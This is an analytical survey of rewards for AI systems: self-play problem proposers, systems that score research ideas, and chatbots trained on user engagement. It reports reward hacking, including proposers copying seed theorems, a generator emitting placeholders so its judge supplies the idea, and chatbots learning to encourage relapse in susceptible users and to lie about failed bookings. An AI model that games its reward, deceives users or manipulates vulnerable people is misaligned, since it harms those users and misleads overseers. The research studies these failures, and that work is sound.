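On mathematics, rewarding the proposer for difficulty did no better than giving it no reward, although the version without a reward was run only once and the others three times. Part of CompassPlay's lead comes from its larger compute budget. When both methods had used about 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay led by only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics, and its mathematics scores varied by about 3 points between runs.

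The reimplemented SOAR used 109 GPU-hours for a tenth as many updates and scored lower than the untrained model on both kinds of test. This is weak evidence against SOAR itself, because the researchers ran their version only once and, with no public code available, built it from the published description with five changes.

### Copying the reference

In a second experiment, on the same 3,323 theorems as Self-Guided Self-Play, the reward for gradient alignment had an obvious loophole. The proposer read a "seed" theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reward compared the gradient for the proposer's new problem with the gradient for the seed's proof, without using any outside reference problems. An exact copy of the seed can have the same gradient and so earn the maximum reward. Restricting the reward to problems that the solver sometimes fails didn't prevent this, because a solver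 that has proved a theorem once may still fail at it most of the time.

The proposer learned to copy its seed problems. *CompassPlay* counts a problem as a copy if its Jaccard similarity to the seed is above 0.8. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words and symbols that the two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either. By iteration 75, 96% of the problems eligible for the reward were copies. In a check at iteration 39, 77.5% were identical to their seeds except for names and spacing. Under a difficulty reward, by contrast, the copying rate fell below 1% by iteration 40.

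The remedy was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor, where $J$ is the Jaccard similarity:

$$r = r_{\cos}\,(1 - J).$$

An exact copy now earns nothing, and the copying rate stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 onwards. The next table shows the average number of extra theorems proved with each reward, compared with the difficulty reward, between iterations 15 and 115. Each version had one run.

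| Proposer's reward | Copies at iteration 115 | Extra theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment alone | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty alone | 0% | −7.9 |
| Alignment × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

Rewarding novelty alone eliminated the copies but gave the worst result, so being different from the seed didn't make a problem useful. The main benefit of the combined reward was speed. It reached the difficulty reward's final total of 2,010 proved theorems after 93 iterations instead of 150, using 2,787 GPU-hours instead of 4,652. By iteration 150, its total was 2,031.

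The novelty factor compares words and symbols as written, so renaming the variables in a copied problem makes it look newer. In a check of the combined reward at iteration 40, the ordinary measure flagged 1.5% of problems as copies. After the researchers standardised the variable names, 4.5% were at least 90% similar to their seeds. A proposer under more optimisation pressure might learn to exploit this. Hiding the reference from the proposer, as in the coding experiment, prevents direct copying.

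### Repetition and padding

Proposers that work outside mathematics and code can also produce material that earns reward without teaching much. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SPELL*, trained one model to write questions about long documents, answer them and check the answers. Their difficulty reward follows a bell curve:

$$r = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \tfrac16.$$

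The reward peaks when the solver succeeds half the time and is zero when the solver always succeeds or always fails. The lemma and the tangle would both earn about 0.08.

In exploratory runs, the proposer tended to ask similar, trivial questions about the same document. Yang and colleagues gave it a memory of the last three solvable questions and instructed it to write a new, harder one. Removing that memory from the finished system lowered the average score on long-document tests from 47.2% to 44.3% and made question difficulty erratic.

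The solver and checker also learned shortcuts. When a fragment of the reference answer was enough for credit, the solver could earn it with phrases such as "The answer is". A checker trained only on its own majority votes eventually marked every answer correct. This also corrupts the proposer's reward, because the solve rate then reflects the checker's errors. Yang and colleagues addressed this by training the checker to agree with a fixed rule on questions where the rule is reliable.

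Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, removed checking altogether so that the proposer could write open-ended requests, such as drafting an email. The proposer writes a request $q$ and a hint $h$. The solver first answers without the hint, and the reward measures how much less likely the hint makes that answer:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\right].$$

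Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th of the answer's $T$ tokens, which are words or parts of words, and $\pi$ is the probability the solver assigns to that token. The reward is high if the hint would have changed the answer a lot. A misleading hint can also do this, so a high reward doesn't show that the hint improved the answer.

Huang and colleagues expected the proposer to pad its hints and repeat its requests, so they penalised both. The penalty for a 500-character hint was 0.09, while $\delta$ averaged about 0.04 to 0.06 in each category of request kept for training. The penalties were precautions, so they are not evidence that the proposer would have done either without them.

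The solver then trains to prefer the answer it gave with the hint to the one it gave without it, but only on the half of the examples with the lowest $\delta$. Huang and colleagues suspect that in the other half the hint often reveals the solution. The system therefore discards the examples that score best on the proposer's main reward. After two rounds, the average score across seven measures rose slightly, from 34.0% to 35.4% for one model and from 42.8% to 43.9% for another. R-Zero improved the first model's mathematics more but made it worse at following instructions, and lowered its average to 32.6%.

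### Whose interest the reward models

Most of these rewards measure how interesting a problem is for a particular learner. With a weak solver, the sum 28 + 13 might earn a reward of 0.875, although people find it dull, and a famous theorem earns nothing once the solver can prove it every time. People's preferences affect these systems in other ways.

| Reward | Whose interest it models | Where people's choices enter |
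|---|---|---|
| Regret (PAIRED) | The learner's | The kinds of environment available and the score |
| Difficulty (Absolute Zero, R-Zero, SPELL) | The learner's | The subject and the instructions to the proposer |
| Effect of a hint (G-Zero) | The learner's | Instructions to write what a real user might ask |
| Progress on reference problems (SOAR, CompassPlay) | The learner's, directed towards chosen goals | The reference problems |
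| Difficulty × Guide's score (Self-Guided Self-Play) | The learner's and the researchers' | The rules for judging quality |

Human taste enters most directly through the Guide. Bailey and colleagues did a long trial run, noted flaws in the problems it produced, and wrote instructions for the Guide to mark down problems with those flaws. The final instructions give the worst complexity rating to conclusions with several unrelated "or" clauses. The Guide's success against these tangles therefore has the same limitation as OMNI's results, because the model was applying a rule its designers had written.

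The researchers' preference for clean statements is a proxy for what helps the solver. It worked slightly better than difficulty alone, but it could reject an ugly problem that teaches a necessary technique, because a problem gets no reward if its conclusion is rated too complex, however relevant that conclusion is. Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest theorems, since the problems that help will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide to favour problems that were soon followed by a proof of the target theorem. That would make the Guide depend less on the researchers' taste and more on what had helped the solver, although the practice problem may not be what led to the proof.

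## Systems that score research ideas for novelty and interest

Testing a research idea usually takes far more work than checking the answer to a mathematics problem. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 experts to carry out one idea each, which took an average of 103 hours. Systems that propose research therefore often rate ideas before testing them, by asking a language model how novel, interesting or feasible each one is.

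### From idea to reviewed paper

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe a system that turns ideas into finished papers without human help, for less than $15 a paper. It works on machine learning, where a computer can run the experiments. The researchers give it a template, which is a small program that already runs a simple experiment, such as training a little language model on Shakespeare. An idea then goes through six steps:

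1. A language model reads the archive of earlier ideas and writes "an interesting new research direction", with a plan for testing it. It revises the idea over several rounds.
2. The same model scores its idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility.
3. The model searches the web and Semantic Scholar, a database of papers. The system discards the idea if it is too similar to published work.
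4. A coding assistant writes and runs the experiments, with up to four more attempts if the code fails. It takes notes on each result and can revise the plan up to five times.
5. The assistant fills in a conference paper template section by section, under instructions to use only real results and citations.
6. GPT-4o reviews the paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and recommends accepting or rejecting it.

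Only the literature search and the experiment bring in information from outside the models. The search can show that an idea is old, but not that a new one is valuable. A plan to train the Shakespeare model on text with every seventh word missing would pass the search if nobody had wanted to try it. The self-rating is also weak evidence, because a model that overrates some type of idea will probably propose it often and rate it highly.

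Lu and colleagues tested the automated reviewer on 500 human-written papers submitted to another conference, ICLR. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones, was 65%, compared with 66% for human reviewers. Human reviewers are a low standard to match. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, cite an experiment in which two NeurIPS panels judged the same papers. An estimated 60% of decisions were arbitrary, compared with the 78% expected from pure chance.

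The automated reviewer was also more lenient than people. It accepted 31% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers, and it missed fewer good ones. Leniency matters more when most candidates are bad. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 generated papers deserve acceptance. At the measured rates, the reviewer would accept about 31 of those 50 and about 295 of the other 950, so only about 9% of the papers it accepted would deserve acceptance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the same role with no adjustment to its threshold, accepted 95% of the papers that the conference had rejected.

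The archive can include the review scores of finished papers. When it does, the model receives those scores as input for generating new ideas, so the system is optimising its ideas to score well with the reviewer.

### How later systems choose ideas

Two later systems, The AI Scientist-v2 and Google's AI co-scientist, relied on people to filter hypotheses, according to *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025). When *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reran the original system for comparison, each idea still came with fields for interestingness, feasibility and novelty.

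Other systems optimise more directly for a model's scores. *FlowPIE* (2026) evolves ideas and rewards them using a language model's 1-to-5 ratings of their novelty and feasibility. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) describes HARPA, which uses a reward model to predict how feasible an idea is but then tests the selected hypotheses in simulations or real trials.

*Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) studies systems that turn every idea into code and score the result with an automatic evaluator, so they work only for tasks that have one. The paper separates two qualities that a novelty score can easily mix up. The first is rarity, measured by the chance that the same generator would produce the idea again. If 3 of 100 candidates express the same idea, that chance is estimated at 0.03. The second is how strongly existing knowledge suggests that the idea will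 work, as judged by a language model. Rarity alone doesn't distinguish original ideas from obviously bad ones, and an idea that is rare for one generator may be commonplace in the field.

### Carrying out the ideas

Si and colleagues ran two linked studies of whether ideas that seem good when proposed lead to good research. In the first, 49 researchers in natural language processing contributed ideas, and 79 reviewers compared these with ideas from the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which were which. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system retrieved related papers, wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the researchers'.

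In the second study, 43 researchers each chose preferred topics and were randomly assigned an idea on one of those topics. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. The table shows average scores out of 10 for the same 43 ideas.

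| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas fell significantly more than the human ideas on all four scores. They started well ahead and ended slightly behind, but the final differences were not significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. The study therefore shows that the model's advantage disappeared, but it is only weak evidence that the model's ideas were worse. Because the ideas were selected at random rather than for high initial scores, the drop is unlikely to be just lucky ratings returning to normal.

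Much of the change in ratings seems to come from what reviewers had assumed. Before the experiments, they often rated an idea assuming it would work. Afterwards they could see the results, and they also noticed missing baselines, poor metrics and high computing requirements. One of the model's ideas, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", had excited reviewers partly because it included a proposed study with native speakers. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six of the model's ideas and none of the human ideas. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

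The weak correlation between the scores before and after is perhaps the most discouraging result for anyone who wants to select ideas by interest. The correlation was moderately negative for excitement about the model's ideas, so choosing the most exciting ones would not have helped.

The ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models and came from a 2024 model, so the gap may differ in size for other research and for current models. Researchers carrying out the model's ideas also spent less time on them (94 hours against 113), although reviewers rated the quality of the code equally and saw almost no difference in how faithfully the projects followed the ideas. Si and colleagues suggest training a model to predict how ideas will turn out and using its predictions as a reward. This would tie the reward to results, but the prediction would still be a proxy that a generator could learn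 to exploit.

### A judge that supplied the missing idea

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which a generator exploited its judge. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to answer research questions taken from accepted conference papers. The judge, a larger model called GPT-OSS-120B, read the question, the generated idea and the real paper's abstract. It gave a reward of 1 if the idea matched the paper's main contribution and 0 otherwise.

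Salimi and colleagues rewarded the generator for arriving at ideas that conference reviewers had already approved, using roughly the top-scoring half of accepted papers. They chose this indirect measure of novelty because they reasoned that language models detect similarity more reliably than novelty. A valuable idea that differs from the published one therefore receives no reward.

In one training run, the average reward stayed near zero until about epoch 6 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then rose sharply and levelled off near 1.0 by epoch 11. The generator had stopped writing ideas and produced only placeholders such as "... your answer here ...". The judge, which was given the real abstract, filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning. It then compared that idea with the abstract, found a good match and gave the reward.

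The reward curve alone looked like successful learning, but the researchers found the problem when they read outputs that had received full marks. They had also seen more ordinary reward hacking, including ideas that were very long, vague, or full of irrelevant detail.

Salimi and colleagues then redesigned the judge, trying more than 50 prompting strategies on 177 examples that seven experts had labelled. In the final version, two copies of the model debate whether the methods match and a third decides. Its precision, the share of rewarded ideas that deserved the reward, was 1.00, compared with 0.85 for a single judge. Its recall, the share of deserving ideas that it rewarded, was 0.30, down from 0.49. They accepted the lower recall because a missed good idea does less damage in training than a reward for a bad one.

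The judge's perfect precision is based on few cases. The reported accuracy and recall imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas deserved the reward and that the judge rewarded about 17 of those. With so few rewards, the true share of undeserved ones could be as high as 16% (the upper end of a 95% interval). The researchers also chose the judge by its results on these same examples, and a generator in training can produce kinds of output that the examples don't include.

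The final system did produce ideas that experts preferred. On 30 open questions from doctoral students, its ideas averaged 3.43 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.83 for the untrained model, and 3.38 against 2.93 for effectiveness. Feasibility was slightly lower, at 3.13 against 3.29. Training may explain only part of the gain, because the trained model wrote ten ideas per question and submitted the one it rated most novel. The experts also judged only the written ideas, and Si and colleagues had found that such judgements predict results poorly.

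### AutoDiscovery and Bayesian surprise

Agarwal and colleagues, who include researchers at Ai2 and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reward a change of belief instead of a judge's opinion. Their system, AutoDiscovery, receives a dataset but no research question. It invents a hypothesis, writes code to test it on the data, and measures how far the result changes a language model's belief. This quantity is called Bayesian surprise:

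$$BS(H) = D_{KL}\big(P(\theta_H \mid \text{result}) \,\|\, P(\theta_H)\big).$$

Here $\theta_H$ is the probability that the data support hypothesis $H$. The system represents the model's uncertainty about $\theta_H$ as a distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how much the distribution after the result differs from the one before, and is zero if they are the same.

To estimate the two distributions, the system asks the model $n$ times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the result and then with it. If the model answers "true" $k_1$ times before and $k_2$ times after, the estimates are

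$$\mathrm{Beta}(1+k_1,\;1+n-k_1) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Beta}(1+k_1+k_2,\;1+2n-k_1-k_2).$$

The average of a $\mathrm{Beta}(a,b)$ distribution is $a/(a+b)$. AutoDiscovery counts a surprise only if this average reaches or crosses 0.5, so that the model no longer rates the same answer as more likely. Suppose $n = 10$ and the model answers "true" 8 times before the experiment and never afterwards. The average falls from $9/12 = 0.75$ to $9/22 \approx 0.41$, which counts as a surprise, with a divergence of about 3.2. If the model still answers "true" 4 times afterwards, the average is $13/22 \approx 0.59$ and there is no surprise, although 6 of the 10 new answers are "false". Because the earlier answers remain in the total, a change from a confident belief counts only if the new answers strongly reverse it.

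AutoDiscovery uses surprises to decide where to look next. It arranges hypotheses in a tree, in which the model writes each new hypothesis after reading the experiments on the branch above it. To choose a branch, it calculates

$$\frac{\text{surprises in the branch}}{N(H)} + C\sqrt{\frac{2\log N(H_{\text{parent}})}{N(H)}},$$

where $N$ counts visits and $C$ sets how much the system explores. The first term favours branches that have produced many surprises, and the second favours branches it has rarely tried. Every surprise counts as 1, however large the divergence.

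With GPT-4o and a budget of 500 hypotheses per dataset, AutoDiscovery found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods across 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, and it found the most in 17 of them. Surprise was measured with the same model that guided the search, so Agarwal and colleagues also asked people with a master's degree or doctorate in science or engineering to rate 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets. The researchers compared Bayesian surprise with three rewards based on asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

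| Reward guiding the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring a change of belief was much better at finding what surprised people than asking for an opinion. But people found the results about equally interesting and useful whichever reward guided the search. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and utility are too subjective to serve as rewards. The table is just as consistent with the simpler reading that surprise adds nothing to usefulness, at least as these raters judged it.

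A surprise shows that a particular model's estimate of whether a particular dataset supports a hypothesis has changed. The model may just have lacked knowledge that specialists already have. Agarwal and colleagues accept this limit because they aim to extend the model's own knowledge, which they expect to approach human knowledge.

A surprise also does not show that the new belief is correct. Surprises more often moved the model from believing a hypothesis to doubting it than the reverse, and a test can fail to detect a real effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model confidently believes 1,000 hypotheses and 900 of them are true. If the tests detect 80% of real effects, they miss 180. If they also correctly find no effect for 95 of the 100 false hypotheses, there are 275 apparent refutations, and about 65% of them are wrong. When the model is better informed, a larger share of the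 results that contradict it are errors. Searching for surprises concentrates the system's effort on such results.

Agarwal and colleagues had annotators check a sample of 175 experiments from one dataset. The annotators judged about 98% to be valid tests and about 98% to have correct code. A valid test with correct code can still give a misleading result by chance, so a surprising result needs a second test on new data.

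### Citations of findings that fail to replicate

Agarwal and colleagues chose surprise partly because Feng Shi and James Evans had found that it often predicts a study's scientific impact. But high-impact results don't always hold. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared citations of papers from the three replication projects described earlier, in psychology, economics and general science. Among 80 papers, those that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. Papers that experts had expected not to replicate also had more citations.

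Criticism doesn't explain why papers that fail to replicate are cited more, since only 12% of a sample of later citations acknowledged the failed replication. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers apply lower standards to results that interest them, which would resemble an AI judge rewarding an exciting idea without checking it. They acknowledge that they can't test this explanation with their data.

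Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, disputes the finding that papers that fail to replicate are cited more. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used a Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, but in their data the mean was 438 citations and the variance 504,639. Raff reanalysed the data in six ways, with different models, citation databases and sets of papers, and never found more citations for papers that failed to replicate. When Raff modelled each field separately, he found no relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science. In medicine, and in a separate set of machine-learning papers, the work that replicated had more citations.

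Serra-Garcia and Gneezy calculated robust standard errors, which don't depend on equal mean and variance, so the objection to their Poisson model is weaker than it looks. The choice of papers may matter more. Raff found 139 papers in the shared data and could not work out how the original analysis had arrived at 80. The three projects repeated 100, 18 and 21 studies, 139 in total, but Serra-Garcia and Gneezy included a study only if experts had bet on whether it would replicate. That seems to have excluded 59 of the psychology studies, so the citation gap may depend on which psychology papers an analysis includes.

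Carol Ting raises another objection in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a blog post that shares the paper's title. Ting questions treating every replication that misses the usual threshold for significance as proof of a false finding. The definition of success makes a large difference. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applied thirteen definitions to one set of replications, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

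The evidence that failed findings attract more citations is therefore fragile, but little evidence suggests that citations favour reliable findings in the social sciences. Dougherty and Horne used 190 replication attempts and statistical checks on 45,144 articles, and found that citation counts predicted research quality only weakly and inconsistently. They also note that citations vary with things unrelated to quality, such as the length of a title and whether it contains a colon. Raff's result for machine learning is more encouraging for systems like The AI Scientist, although it comes from papers that Raff chose largely out of personal interest.

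In *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?*, Demes (2026) describes a proposal to add novelty scores to OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. A language model would read each paper and some of the works it cites, weigh the arguments for and against its novelty, and give it a score from 0 to 100. The method won a competition that judged entries against experts' ratings. Publishing the full method would let anyone check the scores, but it would also make it easier for authors to write papers that score well. Demes asks whether OpenAlex should therefore score only papers that already exist.

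## What happens when the reward is human attention

A system can learn what interests people from what they click on, how long they stay and whether they come back, rather than from a formula or a model's judgement. This observed attention, or engagement, is easy to collect. Social media companies have ranked posts by it for years, and some companies now train chatbots on it, so researchers can measure the effects in products that millions of people use.

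### From behaviour to reward

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe a simple version of the method. They work on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The method has four steps:

1. The app logs each conversation, including requests for a different reply and star ratings.
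2. A rule turns this behaviour into labels. For example, a reply gets a 1 if the user sends at least $K$ more messages after it, and a 0 otherwise. In a conversation with ten replies and $K=2$, the first eight get a 1 and the last two get a 0. Another rule gives a 0 to any reply that the user asked the chatbot to regenerate.
3. A second, smaller language model, called the reward model, learns to predict the label.
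4. The chatbot writes four possible replies, and the app sends the one with the highest predicted score.

If $u_{1:i}$ are the user's messages so far and $r_{1:i-1}$ the chatbot's earlier replies, the score of a new reply $r_i$ is

$$R(r_i) = P(y_i = 1 \mid r_i, u_{1:i}, r_{1:i-1}),$$

where $y_i$ is the label. Other companies use such predictions differently. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). Meta goes further than Chai and trains its chatbots to write replies that score highly.

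The labels record what people did but not why. A user who leaves because the chatbot has answered their question produces the same label as one who leaves out of boredom.

### Longer conversations and return visits

Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned new Chai users to a chatbot with or without a reward model and followed them for thirty days. They tested three reward models, each trained on a different label. The table shows the change relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

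| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward based on predicting whether the conversation would continue lengthened conversations most but did least to bring people back. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the exact gap is uncertain, but conversation length looks like a poor proxy even for another kind of engagement. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar pattern in the logs of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, where the users with the longest sessions tended to have fewer of them. That is only a correlation, and neither study shows whether people were better off for coming back.

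More optimisation pressure produced more engagement. When the Chai chatbot chose among eight replies instead of four, conversations grew by a further 6.9%.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger project at Meta, whose users can create AI characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared how engaging replies were. The team also predicted whether a user would answer within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but found these signals noisy and used them only to select training examples.

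From the public launch in July 2024 to April 2025, Meta released eight new versions and tested each on randomly chosen users for a week. Nie and colleagues measured breadth (how regularly people engaged) and depth (how much they engaged, counting only those who engaged at all). Seven of the eight versions raised both, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%.

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from real users, compared with 50–65% for successful versions, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Training had produced replies that scored well without engaging people. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% over the previous version and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

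A live test can expose this failure within a week because it measures the engagement that the reward model was supposed to predict, but it can't show whether engagement is still a good measure of usefulness.

### Entertainment as a benefit

Chai and Meta built these chatbots largely to entertain, so attention is closer to their purpose than to a research assistant's. Someone who enjoys a conversation and is still glad of it the next day has benefited. *AI as Entertainment* (Kommers and Holtzman, 2026) argues that AI researchers neglect this kind of benefit. They measure both the benefits and the harms of AI's intelligence, but look almost only for harm in its cultural products. The paper says they should also ask whether AI entertainment helps people find meaning, form an identity and connect with others.

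A 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers found that 73% had used AI companions. The most common reason, given by 30%, was that it was entertaining. In a separate five-week study, people's motivation to use AI for practical purposes rose by about 20% and levelled off after the first week, while their motivation to use it for entertainment rose for longer and levelled off at around 30%.

The argument depends on demand, which these figures show, but they don't establish whether a particular product is good for people. Kommers and Holtzman also expect entertainment to become a main source of income for AI companies. If they are right, companies will have strong reasons to optimise for attention before anyone has agreed on how to recognise good entertainment.

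Engagement carries some information about quality. People ask for another reply when the first is bad, and a chatbot that avoids such replies is probably better as well as more popular. But optimising for engagement also strengthens any other behaviour that correlates with engagement.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Explicit approval might seem a safer reward than time spent. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested one such signal, the heart that users could give to a message from Meta AI, Meta's general assistant. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages. New users who gave more hearts were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests.

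They then trained three versions of the assistant, changing only how much weight predicted hearts had alongside the rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

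People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight therefore said goodbye too often. When a user typed gibberish, it repeatedly wished them a good day. Both versions trained on hearts were also more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

The side effects of training an AI system on human attention depend on which behaviour the designer counts as attention. For example, rewarding a chatbot for long conversations could teach it to avoid goodbyes.

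Real users did give more hearts, so the reward model's prediction was correct here, unlike with Meta's version 12. But hearts had stopped tracking helpfulness. The 0.95 correlation did not reveal this, because it concerned only hearts and came from chatbots that had not been trained to collect them. The 28% increase, on a base rate of 0.1%, also amounted to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, while the change in tone affected far more messages.

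Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness usually went together. The version trained with a lower weight on hearts lost little helpfulness and didn't repeat its goodbyes. A weak reward for attention may therefore do little harm when other goals balance it.

### What people click on and what they want to see

Milli and colleagues compared engagement with people's stated preferences in an audit of Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

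The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the newest tweets. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers normally vary. Differences of around 0.2 usually count as small.

| Question | Difference |
|---|---|
| How angry is the author? | +0.47 |
| How angry does the tweet make the reader? | +0.27 |
| How happy does it make the reader? | +0.12 |
| How partisan is it? (political tweets) | +0.24 |
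| Does it express hostility to a political group? (political tweets) | +0.24 |
| How does the reader feel about the opposing side afterwards? (political tweets) | −0.17 |
| Does the reader want to see tweets like it? (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Does the reader want to see tweets like it? (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so attention and preference did not conflict in general. But the political tweets it chose were ones people said they wanted less. Both sets of tweets came from the same users' feeds on the same day, so whom people chose to follow can't fully explain the difference.

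Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the opposing side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opposing side remained about as common. Using stated preferences therefore reduced anger and partisanship but may have isolated readers more from opposing views, although a platform with more than twenty tweets to choose from might do better.

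The audit's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit also covered only single moments, so it doesn't show that ranking changes people's politics over time. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months.

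### Training on users who are easy to influence

Unlike a ranking algorithm, which can only choose among posts that people have written, a chatbot can write something new for each user, including things the user is likely to reward even though they are against the user's interests. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users, because trying it on real ones would be unethical. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations, and the researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot towards highly rated replies and away from badly rated ones.

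In one scenario, users talked about a harmful wish, such as taking drugs again, and rated the chatbot highly if it supported them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another scenario, it tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error the user couldn't see. Admitting the error led to bad ratings, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded.

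These results follow fairly directly from the ratings the researchers built in. A less obvious result came when only 2% of users in the first scenario rewarded encouragement and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart from clues in each user's description, encouraging the 2% and advising everyone else well. It still did so when the descriptions didn't say that the 2% were gullible.

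A calculation with invented numbers shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose that most users approve of sound advice 80% of the time and of encouragement 10% of the time. The other 2% approve of sound advice 20% of the time and of encouragement 90% of the time. Sound advice for everyone earns an average approval of

$$0.98 \times 0.80 + 0.02 \times 0.20 = 0.788,$$

and encouragement for everyone earns 0.116. A chatbot that treats the two groups differently earns

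$$0.98 \times 0.80 + 0.02 \times 0.90 = 0.802.$$

Training for average approval therefore favours the chatbot that tells the groups apart. A company looking only at the average would see a 1.4-point rise, much like any other small improvement.

Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity also did not detect the change. With 2% of users open to manipulation, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using a language model to discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

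The same training produced harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are small and old by current standards, and no real people took part. The experiments show what behaviour this kind of reward can produce, but not how often real users give such ratings or how strongly a commercial system would respond to them.

### Approval of wrong answers

Paid evaluators might be harder to exploit than users, because the model has no information about the person who will judge it. Companies commonly use evaluators' judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model to predict what people prefer and a language model to score well on those predictions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes a model more correct or only more convincing.

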